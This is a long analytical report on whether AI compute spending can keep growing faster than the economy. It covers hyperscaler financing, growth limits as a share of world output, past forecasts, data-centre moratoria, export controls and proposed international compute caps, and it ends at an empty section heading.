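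None of the four largest builders cut its plans for lack of money. Amazon expects to spend significantly more in 2027, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (Bao 鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of its call with investors. Gerut reports that Alphabet's capex should reach $300 billion that year. Smaller companies had more trouble. Firmus, an Australian data-centre company, pulled back from a planned share listing in October, according to *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* (Mathis, 2026). Minevich cites figures showing that worldwide funding for AI companies fell from $239 billion in the first quarter to $103 billion in the third, although a few very large deals can distort a single quarter's total.

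### Whether the builders can carry it

The largest companies earn a great deal and could stop the cash outflow whenever they chose. Alphabet would have had positive free cash flow in the third quarter if it had spent 18% less on capex. Its operating income was $40.6 billion, 30% more than a year earlier. Amazon's operating cash flow rose 29% to $168.3 billion over twelve months, according to Amazon (2026). The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* notes that all five hyperscalers are profitable and that all except Oracle hold large cash reserves. For most of them, more expensive financing would slow growth long before it threatened their survival.

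They also have orders. Amazon's cloud unit has a backlog of $578 billion, and Microsoft's commercial customers have signed for $677 billion of future services, 73% more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). The two backlogs total $1.26 trillion, or about 2.6 years of the companies' combined capex at the third-quarter rate. Customers are taking new capacity almost as soon as Amazon installs it. The analyst Luke Lango described Alphabet's difficulty as paying for the buildout rather than finding demand for it.

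But a backlog becomes revenue only if customers can pay, and some of the largest customers depend on outside investors. Amazon's list of new cloud agreements includes OpenAI, Meta, Oracle and Nvidia, which are all part of the same buildout. Suppliers expect income from Anthropic's spending commitments of about $900 billion, which Anthropic will have to meet from revenue it does not yet have or from new capital. If investors stopped funding the laboratories, the laboratories would order less, and cloud companies could borrow less against those orders. Orders also increase the need for finance at first, because a cloud company has to build the capacity before the customer pays to use it.

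The companies' flexibility also depends on what they are buying, since they can cancel next year's chips more easily than a twenty-year lease. Microsoft now spends about 75% of its capex on short-lived equipment such as processors, up from half the year before. That makes its spending easier to cut, but the equipment needs replacing sooner. Meta (2026) reported operating income of $13 billion, 37% lower than a year before, so it had less profit to draw on while its spending plans grew.

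The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank's main concern is that the many links between lenders, suppliers and customers make it easier for stress to spread through the financial system. Hedge funds had already amplified some of the market's swings by selling to reduce their debts. The Bank thinks that in a worse shock, losses on shares could force global investors to sell government bonds as well. It also thinks the demand for capital may be pushing up interest rates around the world, in which case the buildout is making its own borrowing more expensive.

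But the Bank found that the autumn's falls had done little damage to other markets, and that AI investment was still supporting economic growth. It expects the companies' financing needs to grow in 2027. It warns that things could go badly if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue, but gives no date or probability for that.

The balance-sheet argument is stronger for Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon than for the companies that build on their behalf. These three would stop investing entirely only if their main businesses collapsed or their managers chose to stop. A slowdown would only require investors to withhold funding that, on current trends, approaches half of capex within two years of the crossing.

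### Signs of tightening finance

Trouble should appear first among borrowers like CoreWeave, and it already has. The signs are whether they can still sell new bonds, what yield they have to pay, and whether lenders insist on stricter conditions. Several months without a bond sale would be a stronger sign than one month of high yields. Other signs would be more companies abandoning share listings, as Firmus did, and suppliers having to guarantee more of their customers' debts.

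A more serious sign would be a rise in the extra interest that the strongest companies pay compared with governments. In early November, insuring CoreWeave's debt cost about eight times as much as insuring Nvidia's, so lenders were still distinguishing sharply between the two. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) describes a widening divide among the hyperscalers, as some rely more on capital markets and Microsoft does not. If borrowing became much more expensive for Microsoft too, it would mean investors were doubting the whole industry and not just its weakest companies.

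Companies' spending plans for 2027 will show whether any of this has affected chip orders. Alphabet has promised more detail on its capex with its fourth-quarter results. A cut that a company blames on late deliveries, as Microsoft did, mostly postpones the computing. But if a company cut spending to protect free cash flow while customers were still waiting for capacity, that would mean finance had become the limit.

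## How long spending can grow faster than the economy

Even if lenders keep lending and no AI company fails, capex can't grow faster than the world economy forever. Capex is part of world output, so its share rises every year that it grows faster. To estimate when its growth must slow, we need the present share, how fast it is rising and some idea of how high it could go.

### The share of world output

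In May 2026 Epoch AI expected AI capex to approach $1 trillion a year during 2026, which is almost 1% of world output. Suppose the whole industry tried to quadruple its compute every year, as OpenAI did up to 2025. With price-performance improving 30% a year, spending would have to grow each year by a factor of

4 / 1.3 ≈ 3.1

The table starts from spending of $1 trillion in 2027. It assumes that world output is $120 trillion that year and grows 5% a year, including inflation. The last column shows the analysts' consensus for hyperscaler capex, taken from Vanguard.

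| Year | Capex for fourfold compute growth | Share of world output | Capex growing 70% a year | Share of world output | Analysts' consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1 trillion | 0.8% | $1 trillion | 0.8% | $1.1 trillion |
| 2028 | $3.1 trillion | 2.4% | $1.7 trillion | 1.3% | $1.2 trillion |
| 2029 | $9.5 trillion | 7% | $2.9 trillion | 2.2% | $1.1 trillion |
| 2030 | $29 trillion | 21% | $4.9 trillion | 3.5% | $1.2 trillion |

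The world invests about a quarter of its output in everything from houses to railways. If computing spending grew fourfold each year, it would take most of that investment by 2030 and exceed the world's entire output two years later. At 70% a year, spending would take longer to reach the same limits.

For any limit on the share, the time left is

years = ln(highest share / present share) / ln(spending growth / output growth)

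If AI capex can't exceed 5% of world output, it reaches that limit 1.7 years after 2027 if compute grows fourfold a year, or 3.7 years after 2027 if spending grows 70% a year. With a limit of 10%, the figures are 2.3 and 5.2 years. The exact limit matters less when spending grows faster, since doubling it adds eight months in the first case and seventeen in the second.

The largest public projects give a rough idea of what a country will pay for one technology. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) puts the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, at about 1% of American GDP, and American spending on nuclear weapons at about 4.5% for several years after the war. NASA's budget peaked at about 0.5% of GDP during the Apollo programme. (A later report on AI gives 2.2% for Apollo, but NASA spent $4.5 billion in 1966, when GDP was $815 billion.) Those projects did not have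 to make a profit, and companies can invest more than a government would if they earn the money back. Still, the highest figure comes from one country in an arms race, so 5% of world output seems a generous limit for private companies.

The limit could also arrive sooner than the table suggests. Telecompaper reports a forecast that nine cloud companies will spend over $1.5 trillion in 2027, which would bring the limit forward by about four months on the fourfold path. Some of that money will pay for higher prices. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) forecasts that memory chips will take 47% of cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while the total rises 50%. For every $100 these companies spend in 2026, they would spend $150 in 2027, but the amount left for everything except memory would fall from $53 to $48, so all of the growth would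 go to memory. Some of the extra spending will buy more memory rather than cover higher prices, and 68% is a surprisingly high share. But if higher memory prices cancelled a year's whole gain in price-performance, quadrupling compute that year would take four times the spending instead of 3.1 times.

### How long the leading laboratories can outgrow the rest

The world doesn't have to triple its capex yet for OpenAI and Anthropic to quadruple their compute, because they can take a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that the two used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute grows fourfold a year and the world's threefold, their share rises by a third each year:

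share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

The laboratories' share of the total doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. After that, the laboratories can grow only as fast as the total.

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of the world's AI compute can't get close to 100%, because Google and Meta own about a third and need much of that themselves. If the two companies can get half of the total, their growth can continue until early 2029 if the world total triples each year. But chip sales have been growing only about 2.5-fold a year. If total compute grows at that rate, the two companies would reach half of it around the end of 2027.

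The lower rate also fits an older forecast. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025 to support a scenario about rapid AI progress, projected that the world's AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. At that rate, the total would have been a little over 18 million at the end of 2025, and chip makers had sold about 20 million by then.

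The laboratories have already begun to get compute from each other. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre that has about 300,000 H100-equivalents and belongs to Elon Musk's xAI. Anthropic probably had a little over 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the deal alone could increase its compute by more than a quarter without adding to the world's total.

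OpenAI's own forecast implies somewhat slower growth. The company expected its data centres to draw "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold before. If newer chips keep improving computing per watt at the same yearly rate as in 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's compute would grow about 3.3-fold a year.

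Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop when the laboratories can no longer grow faster than the industry as a whole. Companies would still install new chips every year and could train new models on the compute they had, but the growth rate would have to fall unless the whole industry sped up.

### Whether AI could pay for its own growth

AI could raise the limit by making the economy grow much faster. If output grows as quickly as capex, capex's share of output stays constant and spending can keep growing. But supporting fourfold growth in compute would take an extraordinary boom.

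Economists often use "explosive growth" to mean world output rising more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. If computing's share of output stayed constant, 30% output growth would allow 30% more spending each year. With compute per dollar also rising 30% a year, that spending would buy 1.3 × 1.3 ≈ 1.7 times as much compute each year. If the share could rise up to a limit of 20% of world output, fourfold compute growth could last 3.7 years, compared with 3.0 years in an ordinary economy. If spending grew only 70% a year, explosive growth would extend the time to the same limit from 6.6 years to about 12. Sustaining fourfold growth for long would also require AI to bring down chip prices far more quickly, for example by improving chip design or automating the factories.

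AI labs' revenue has recently grown fast enough to make such a boom seem more plausible. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August, which is growth of 7.5-fold a year. Two more years at that pace would bring it to nearly $6 trillion, or about 5% of world output, so revenue, like capex, could not keep growing that fast for long. The pace had risen from 4.7-fold in 2025, but Epoch AI expects it to slow as the two companies approach the size of today's largest firms.

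Epoch AI built a model of the whole process, GATE (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model). In the model, investment buys chips and research, which let AI do a larger share of the tasks people are paid to do. Output rises, and part of the increase is reinvested in AI. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), calculates each year's investment by assuming a planner who maximizes the value of people's consumption over time. The planner knows how the technology will develop and pays extra for expanding too quickly.

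In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) estimate that this planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. They explain that workers worldwide are paid about $50 trillion a year, so if AI could eventually do all of that work, reaching that point even slightly sooner would justify enormous spending.

A private investor would value the same project very differently. Suppose it would bring full automation forward by a year, which is worth $50 trillion. If it has a 10% chance of working and the investor would keep 20% of the benefit, it is worth

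$50 trillion × 0.1 × 0.2 = $1 trillion

which is close to what companies now spend. The two fractions are only illustrations, but moderate doubts can evidently close most of the gap between the planner and the market.

Potlogea and Ho tried to represent such doubts in the model. They assumed that developers would fail to capture much of the benefit of their research. This alone hardly changed the first year's investment, so they added a 50% chance that AI could never do more than 30% of tasks. With both changes, the optimal investment was still about 15% of world output. They suggest other reasons for the difference, including expected taxes and regulation, investors' habit of following one another, and mistakes in the model that investors can see.

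Mistakes seem likely to account for much of it. The model's default version predicts that world output will grow 23% in 2027. Economists in Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* reacted with disbelief, and Potlogea and Ho also consider such growth extremely unlikely, though the prediction assumes an enormous investment in 2025 that the world didn't make. A more basic problem is that the model lets AI replace workers in every task without robots or other equipment. Epoch AI's announcement of the model, *GATE* (2025), calls its immediate jump in investment unrealistic and advises against reading the results as precise predictions. The model gives a reason to think that far more investment could be worthwhile if AI can replace most human work, but it is much weaker evidence about how much anyone will invest.

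### Why investors go in steps

Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that investors would never commit such sums at once. A thousandfold increase in compute would cost at least a thousand times as much, and nobody knows what it would earn. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief. Investors would rather pay for a tenfold increase, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide whether to fund the next one.

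Each step also takes longer than the last. The time between planning a project and putting it to use, the lead time, depends on what a laboratory has to obtain:

| What the laboratory needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
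| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

On average, lead time grows by about a year for every tenfold increase. In 2025 OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and the total was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace OpenAI would own a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Edelman and Ho expected longer lead times to delay this until around 2035, which would mean average growth of about 1.5-fold a year.

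Edelman and Ho get a five-year delay by letting the waits accumulate, because each investment has to wait for the results of earlier ones. Adding one year for each tenfold increase in spending would delay the cluster only until 2032 or 2033, since going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two such increases.

They also gave several reasons why the slowdown could be smaller. Companies can seek permits before they have the money, and xAI built the first part of Colossus in 122 days instead of the usual one or two years. With better tests, investors might learn what a model will earn before customers use it. A government could pay to speed up construction. A laboratory could also keep increasing the compute for its largest training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of its total compute.

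The slowdown hasn't come so far. OpenAI's compute budget roughly tripled in 2026, to $50 billion. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026) reports testimony by the company's president, Greg Brockman, that it spent about $30 million in 2017. Spending therefore grew an average of 2.3-fold a year over nine years, and growth sped up at the scale where Edelman and Ho expected it to slow. Construction has been fast too. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold a year.

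The most likely reason is that investors did not have to wait for the next cluster to learn what AI could earn. Anthropic's revenue run rate more than tripled in one quarter on the compute it already had. TSMC's factories do have longer lead times, but these have caused shortages more than they have made investors hesitate.

OpenAI's plans for the following years look more like Edelman and Ho's forecast. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, describes a July presentation that puts compute and infrastructure at about $856 billion from 2026 to 2030. If spending starts at $50 billion and grows by a steady factor g,

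50 × (1 + g + g² + g³ + g⁴) = 856

which gives g ≈ 1.65. With price-performance improving 30% a year, OpenAI's compute would grow about 2.1-fold a year after 2026, roughly half its earlier rate in percentage-multiple terms. If spending instead rose 2.5-fold in 2027, in line with the company's forecast for its data centres, the total would leave room for growth of only about 33% a year from 2028 to 2030.

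Such plans change quickly. The February target was $600 billion, which implies steady growth of 45% a year, and the July figure is 43% higher. Stan points out that the February figure may cover only compute while the July figure includes other infrastructure, and that OpenAI's partners pay for much of the construction. The revision still fits the idea that investment proceeds in steps, although Edelman and Ho expected steps to take much longer than five months. What they forecast for the near term is behind schedule, and it is too early to judge their prediction of trendless years spent waiting for a trillion-dollar cluster.

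### How earlier warnings turned out

People have predicted an end to this kind of growth since they first measured it. In 2018 OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* reported that the compute in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold in about six years, doubling every three and a half months. It acknowledged that cost would eventually limit the trend, but argued that absolute limits were far away because the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware.

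Carey, writing for the forecasting project AI Impacts, estimated how long spending could keep growing at this rate. The largest AI experiment had cost about $10 million, and the cost was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. A technology company willing to spend its whole research budget, about $20 billion, could keep up for another 3.5 to 4.5 years. The American government could keep up for five or six years by spending 1% of GDP, or perhaps ten if specialised chips made computing a thousand times cheaper.

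The trend ended sooner than that. According to *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, the compute used in the largest training run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after about ten doublings in the previous three years. GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, may have cost $5 to $12 million, about as much as Carey's starting point and less than a thousandth of the private limit. Carey was right that the trend couldn't last, but it ended for reasons unrelated to the limit. Growth must slow by the time spending reaches a limit, but companies can lose interest in spending more long before then.

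In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, another guest post for AI Impacts, Garfinkel argued that if compute had grown faster than people realised, each increase must have achieved less than they thought. Progress should therefore slow soon and leave people underwhelmed by how far AI had come. Garfinkel offered this as the default reading of the data and acknowledged there might be good arguments against it. The forecast was wrong. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, more slowly than before 2018, but the models have become far more capable.

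In *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Musser (2022) repeated the cost calculation with newer prices. On the old trend, training one model would cost more than American GDP by June 2026. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, that date would move back by only eleven months. By the end of 2025, training one model would also require every AI chip in every data centre for three years. They correctly concluded that the trend would break within two or three years and might already have done so.

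Lohn and Musser wrongly expected researchers to turn partly away from buying more compute and towards better algorithms and models for particular tasks. ChatGPT came out ten months later, and companies have spent more on compute every year since. Lohn and Musser had shown that growth of more than tenfold a year was impossible, but companies could still afford fivefold growth, which was enough to keep compute at the centre of AI research.

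The next warning concerns the years after 2028, so it can't be tested yet. Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, estimated that the computing power of the largest training systems was growing 3.55-fold a year and their cost 2.35-fold. At that rate, a system costing about $25 billion in 2026 would be followed by one costing $140 billion in 2028 and another costing $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considered the $140 billion system barely plausible and the $770 billion system impossible without a transformative commercial success. If budgets then stopped growing, computing power would grow only as fast as price-performance, about 1.4-fold a year. The 2,000-fold increase expected between 2022 and 2028 would take another 22 years to repeat.

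A reader of the essay thought this overstated the slowdown, because chip designers would have to accept lower profits when demand weakened. Nesov replied that removing those profits could cut the cost of a system by at most about 60%, which would save less than three of the 22 years. The reader also expected chip production to keep growing 30% a year and chips to improve 20% a year. Together, these rates give growth of 56% a year, so the next 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years.

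Under OpenAI's July plan, Nesov's 2028 system looks affordable. Each dollar of equipment costs about 25 cents a year, including running costs, so a $140 billion system would cost $35 billion a year, roughly a quarter of the compute budget the plan implies for 2028. The $770 billion system of 2030 would cost about $190 billion a year, just over half of the implied budget for that year. That budget also has to cover serving customers, and OpenAI can afford it only if its revenue rises from $36 billion to something like the $350 billion it expects by then.

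## How governments and the public could change the incentive

Computing could stop growing while still profitable if voters or governments turned against it. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers restates a 2010 argument that allows for this. According to the argument, people will build AI as intelligent as themselves within centuries, and more intelligent AI within decades after that. Each generation of AI will then design a better one, until AI is as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. Each step is conditional on "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent beings.

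Situational defeaters are circumstances such as a catastrophe, a shortage of resources or a credit crunch among data-centre builders. Motivational defeaters are choices. People may lose interest in building more advanced AI, or decide to prevent it, for example by banning data centres.

Chalmers put no probability on either kind of defeater but considered motivational ones more likely. He could not rule out a disastrous war, but thought energy and money would probably last for many generations of AI. He thought governments might well try to prevent advanced AI by legal, financial or military means, though perhaps not indefinitely. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy, they agreed that the American government would not try, because holding back would only make it more likely that another country built the technology first.

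A few years of flat computing would hardly affect an argument about centuries, especially since Chalmers expected software to be the main obstacle, but they would matter much more to a forecast for 2030. If purchases grow 2.2-fold a year, delaying all purchases by a year cuts what companies buy in any given year by more than half.

### Refused permits

American opposition to data centres grew quickly in 2026. Local governments passed 173 temporary bans in June, compared with eight in June 2025 (Davis and Olson, 2026, *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*). By the end of October there were more than 300. Residents worry about electricity prices, water, noise and land. Voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres on 3 November, and backed restrictions or bans in all but one (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

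Local bans have delayed few projects so far. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* cites SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks construction site by site, which found that about 21 gigawatts of planned capacity lay in areas with moratoria but only 2.3 gigawatts of it was likely to be late. Most of the other projects in those areas already had legal protection or would not need the blocked approval until the ban had expired. The firm expected 38 gigawatts to open in 2027.

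Data Center Watch, a project of the security company 10a Labs, gives higher figures. It counted 75 contested projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter and 45 blocked or delayed projects worth $68 billion in the second, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). At $38 billion per gigawatt, these projects total about 5 gigawatts. Some of them might never have opened anyway, so SemiAnalysis's count is probably the better estimate of lost computing.

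State governments can do more. In July New York imposed the first statewide moratorium on new data centres, covering those that need more than 50 megawatts (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026). It has delayed nearly one gigawatt of planned capacity. Oregon has stopped issuing air and water permits to data centres until July 2027.

Texas matters most, because SemiAnalysis expects it to provide close to 30% of the capacity that opens in the United States in 2028. The state froze environmental permits in September. It resumed issuing them in November, after Governor Greg Abbott lost the election to Gina Hinojosa (Hawking, 2026, *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition*). Hinojosa takes office in January and has promised a new moratorium until the legislature passes protections for residents. The regular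 session runs until the end of May, and new laws might take effect in late summer, so the pause could last four to eight months.

Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, forecast 62.2 gigawatts of new American capacity in 2028. If Texas adds 30% of that, evenly through the year, and every project slips by the full length of the pause, the amount that moves into 2029 is

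62.2 × 0.30 × 4/12 ≈ 6 gigawatts

62.2 × 0.30 × 8/12 ≈ 12 gigawatts

Additions in 2028 would then be 1.3 to 1.5 times those of 2027, instead of 1.6 times. The actual loss should be smaller, because many developers already have their permits and others will rush to get them before January. The capacity due in 2027 is even safer, because builders have already started on about three quarters of what is planned in the 20 largest states.

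A refused permit therefore mostly delays computing or sends it elsewhere. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) suggests that the industry could go from being short of buildings to being short of chips. If it does, a chip that cannot go to Texas will go to another site, and the world's total computing power will hardly change. The total would be noticeably lower if enough places refused at once. The United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the 2025 survey of AI supercomputers, so other countries would find it hard to make up for a long US moratorium. Opposition groups have also appeared in Europe, Australia and South Africa.

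Delays also make building less attractive. If a developer has spent half the cost of a project when work stops for a year, investors who require a 10% annual return need an extra 5% of the total cost to make up for the delay. Oracle has taken steps to protect itself from the costs of delays to Project Jupiter, a $165 billion development in New Mexico held up by local opposition, permits and power supply.

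### Electricity charges and taxes

Politicians who do not want to stop construction often want developers to pay more. In September the House of Representatives passed a bill that would require state regulators to consider charging data centres for the cost of the electricity they use, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026). Maine has ended its tax incentives for data centres. Texas exempts them from sales tax, at a projected cost of nearly $3.3 billion, and its newly elected senator, James Talarico, wants to end the exemption, according to Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026).

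Such charges are small next to the price of the equipment. The table assumes a one-gigawatt data centre that costs $38 billion, with 60% spent on servers. Paying it off and running it costs $9.5 billion a year. The table also assumes electricity at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour and uses the Texas state sales tax of 6.25%.

| Change | Extra cost per year | Rise in yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity price doubles | $0.7 billion | 7% |
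| Servers become subject to sales tax | $0.4 billion | 4% |
| Investors require 15% instead of 10% | $1.4 billion | 15% |

Together, the higher electricity price and the sales tax would reduce the computing that a fixed budget buys by about 10%. When purchases grow 2.2-fold a year, that would delay them by seven weeks. If only one state raised its charges, some developers would build in another. Barkin and colleagues are likewise less concerned about conditions than about pauses, because a developer who can afford to meet new conditions can keep building.

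### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. In April 2025 it extended the limits to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with them. Nvidia expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the following quarter, or about 15% of what it might have sold, but still took in $46.7 billion. In December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue.

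While chips are scarce, export controls mainly change who gets them, because TSMC can use the same production lines to make chips for an American customer. In a slump, the controls would reduce the number of chips made, because chip makers would lose Chinese buyers when they needed them. The controls also give China a reason to fund its own chip industry, even where imported chips would be cheaper. Enforcement is also imperfect, if the autumn report is right that billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's chips had reached China.

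### Liability and licences

Liability rules make a company pay for harm its products cause. If a laboratory had a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, full liability would cost it an average of $1 billion a year, or 2% of OpenAI's compute budget for 2026. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue for developers of general-purpose models. At OpenAI's third-quarter revenue rate, the maximum fine would be about $1.2 billion. Costs of this size would change few chip orders, although an uninsurable risk of bankruptcy might frighten lenders.

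A licence can matter much more, because a model earns nothing if nobody is allowed to sell it. If a model earns its money in the year before a better one replaces it, a three-month wait for approval would cost a quarter of the revenue, though the laboratory could use its chips to run older models in the meantime. Quick licensing would delay some spending, and frequent refusals would reduce it. If only one country refused, developers would have a reason to train and sell their models elsewhere. The United States was not close to having a federal licensing system in September, when *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported that Congress was not expected to vote on AI regulation soon.

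### An international limit

Some researchers want governments to cap AI computing. A draft treaty published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in November 2025 would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and have inspectors monitor any group of more than 16 H100s. A thousand H100s running at 40% of their rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic would reach the training limit in about a month. Companies could still run existing models, so their chips would keep some value. But laboratories would have little reason to buy more chips for training, and investors could no longer hope for much better models. Of all these measures, this one would most clearly lower total computing.

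Governments that did not trust each other would need to know where the chips were, what they were being used for and how many more the factories were making. They would also have to agree on the consequences for a country that cheated. New production is the easiest part to monitor because nearly all leading AI chips depend on a few companies, including TSMC, ASML and three memory makers. Large data centres are also hard to hide because they use so much power.

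Finding every existing chip would be harder. If inspectors failed to find 1% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, 200,000 would be unaccounted for, nearly twice as many as OpenAI had at the end of 2023. In a month, those chips could do about 200 times as much computing as the draft treaty allows for one training run.

Chalmers had a similar worry about a proposal by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel for an "AI Nanny", an AI that would stop anyone from building another advanced system until people understood the risks. A nanny would be harder to build than an ordinary system of the same intelligence, so by the time it was ready, somebody would probably have built a better ordinary system. Preventing this would take enormous coordination, and a single breakaway project could undermine it.

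An agreement needs near-perfect inspection to prevent every dangerous model, but much less to end exponential growth in computing. Even if 1% of buyers cheated, the world's computing stock would no longer grow quickly. The objection about breakaway projects is therefore a good reason to doubt that a treaty would make the world safe, but a weaker reason to expect computing to keep growing.

### Public money and rivalry

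Governments also strengthen the incentive to expand computing. They subsidise chip factories, order AI for their armed forces and fear falling behind one another. The table compares some large commitments with the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which averaged about $16 billion a week in the third quarter of 2026.

| Commitment | Amount | Equivalent time at the four companies' pace |
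|---|---|---|
| American grants for chip factories, CHIPS Act, 2022 | $39 billion | 17 days |
| China's third national chip fund, 2024 | About $47 billion | 20 days |
| European plan for AI "gigafactories", 2025 | €20 billion | 10 days |
| Pentagon contracts with four AI developers, 2025 | Up to $0.8 billion | 8 hours |

The public commitments also cover several years. Subsidies for chip factories move production as much as they increase it, since the American grants were meant to bring factories home from Asia. They would matter more in a slump, when they could keep open a factory that private customers no longer needed. Tax rules also help, because since 2025 American companies have been able to deduct the whole cost of new equipment in its first year. For a server that they would otherwise write off evenly over five years, the earlier deduction is worth about 3% of the price if investors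 require a 10% annual return.

State-backed data centres can be much larger. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which would cost about $190 billion at the American price per gigawatt. The Gulf states can invest through sovereign funds, and local opposition is less likely to stop their projects. But $190 billion is less than the four American companies spent in the third quarter.

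Military demand is small by comparison. In 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Military orders may have grown since, but they would have to reach about 80 times that total each year to replace half of what Anthropic and OpenAI now earn.

In an arms race, governments could spend far more. American output is about $31 trillion a year, so the 1% of output that went to the Manhattan Project would now be $310 billion, less than half of what the four companies plan to spend in 2026. The 4.5% that the country spent on nuclear weapons after the war would be $1.4 trillion, nearly twice what the companies plan to spend. The American government could therefore pay for everything the companies plan if it spent as large a share of output on AI as it once spent on nuclear weapons. But spending that grew 70% a year from today's level would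 pass 4.5% of output in about fifteen months.

Rivalry may not require spending on that scale, either. In the 2025 survey of AI supercomputers, the United States had about five times as much computing power as China. If the US government only wanted to stay ahead, it could let American spending fall a long way before China caught up. Rivalry makes a complete stop unlikely without an agreement that both countries can verify, but it is a much weaker reason to expect public money to keep computing growing at its present rate after private investors have left.

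### Signs of a change

The first test will be how long the new pause in Texas lasts. If it continues well past the end of the legislative session in May, forecasts for 2028 should come down. New York's governor also has to decide on a stricter bill that lawmakers are sending her (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*). Virginia matters more because it has one of the country's largest concentrations of data centres. A state senator there has proposed a three-year moratorium, according to DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits*.

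On 1 July, a data center moratorium was "not on the table" in Congress, according to Siegel and Portuondo (2026) in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*. By mid-November, leading House Democrats were calling for a national one, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Democrats won control of Congress that month, but they would need two thirds of both chambers to override a veto, and Trump strongly supports the industry. Republican votes for a moratorium, or a promise of one from a leading 2028 presidential candidate, would therefore be a stronger sign that it could become law than more Democratic votes.

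Polls are more useful when they measure how much people care. In October 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centres, but most midterm voters did not consider the issue one of the most important, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). Of the 34 winning governors it counted, 32 supported tighter rules and only 12 supported bans or moratoria. A forecaster would have more reason to worry if governors who support bans or moratoria started refusing permits to projects already under construction, or if several hyperscalers cut their capital spending because they had nowhere to put their chips.

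Serious talks between the United States and China about registering chips would be a sign that a limit had become possible. The clearest sign of government support for continued growth would be a commitment to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on computing, or a guarantee of the debts of the companies that build it.

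## What happened when investment fell before

Spending on chips has dropped sharply several times, and other technologies have lost their funding altogether. We can use these episodes to test the idea that chip makers would cut construction rather than research in a slump.

### The chip industry's own slumps

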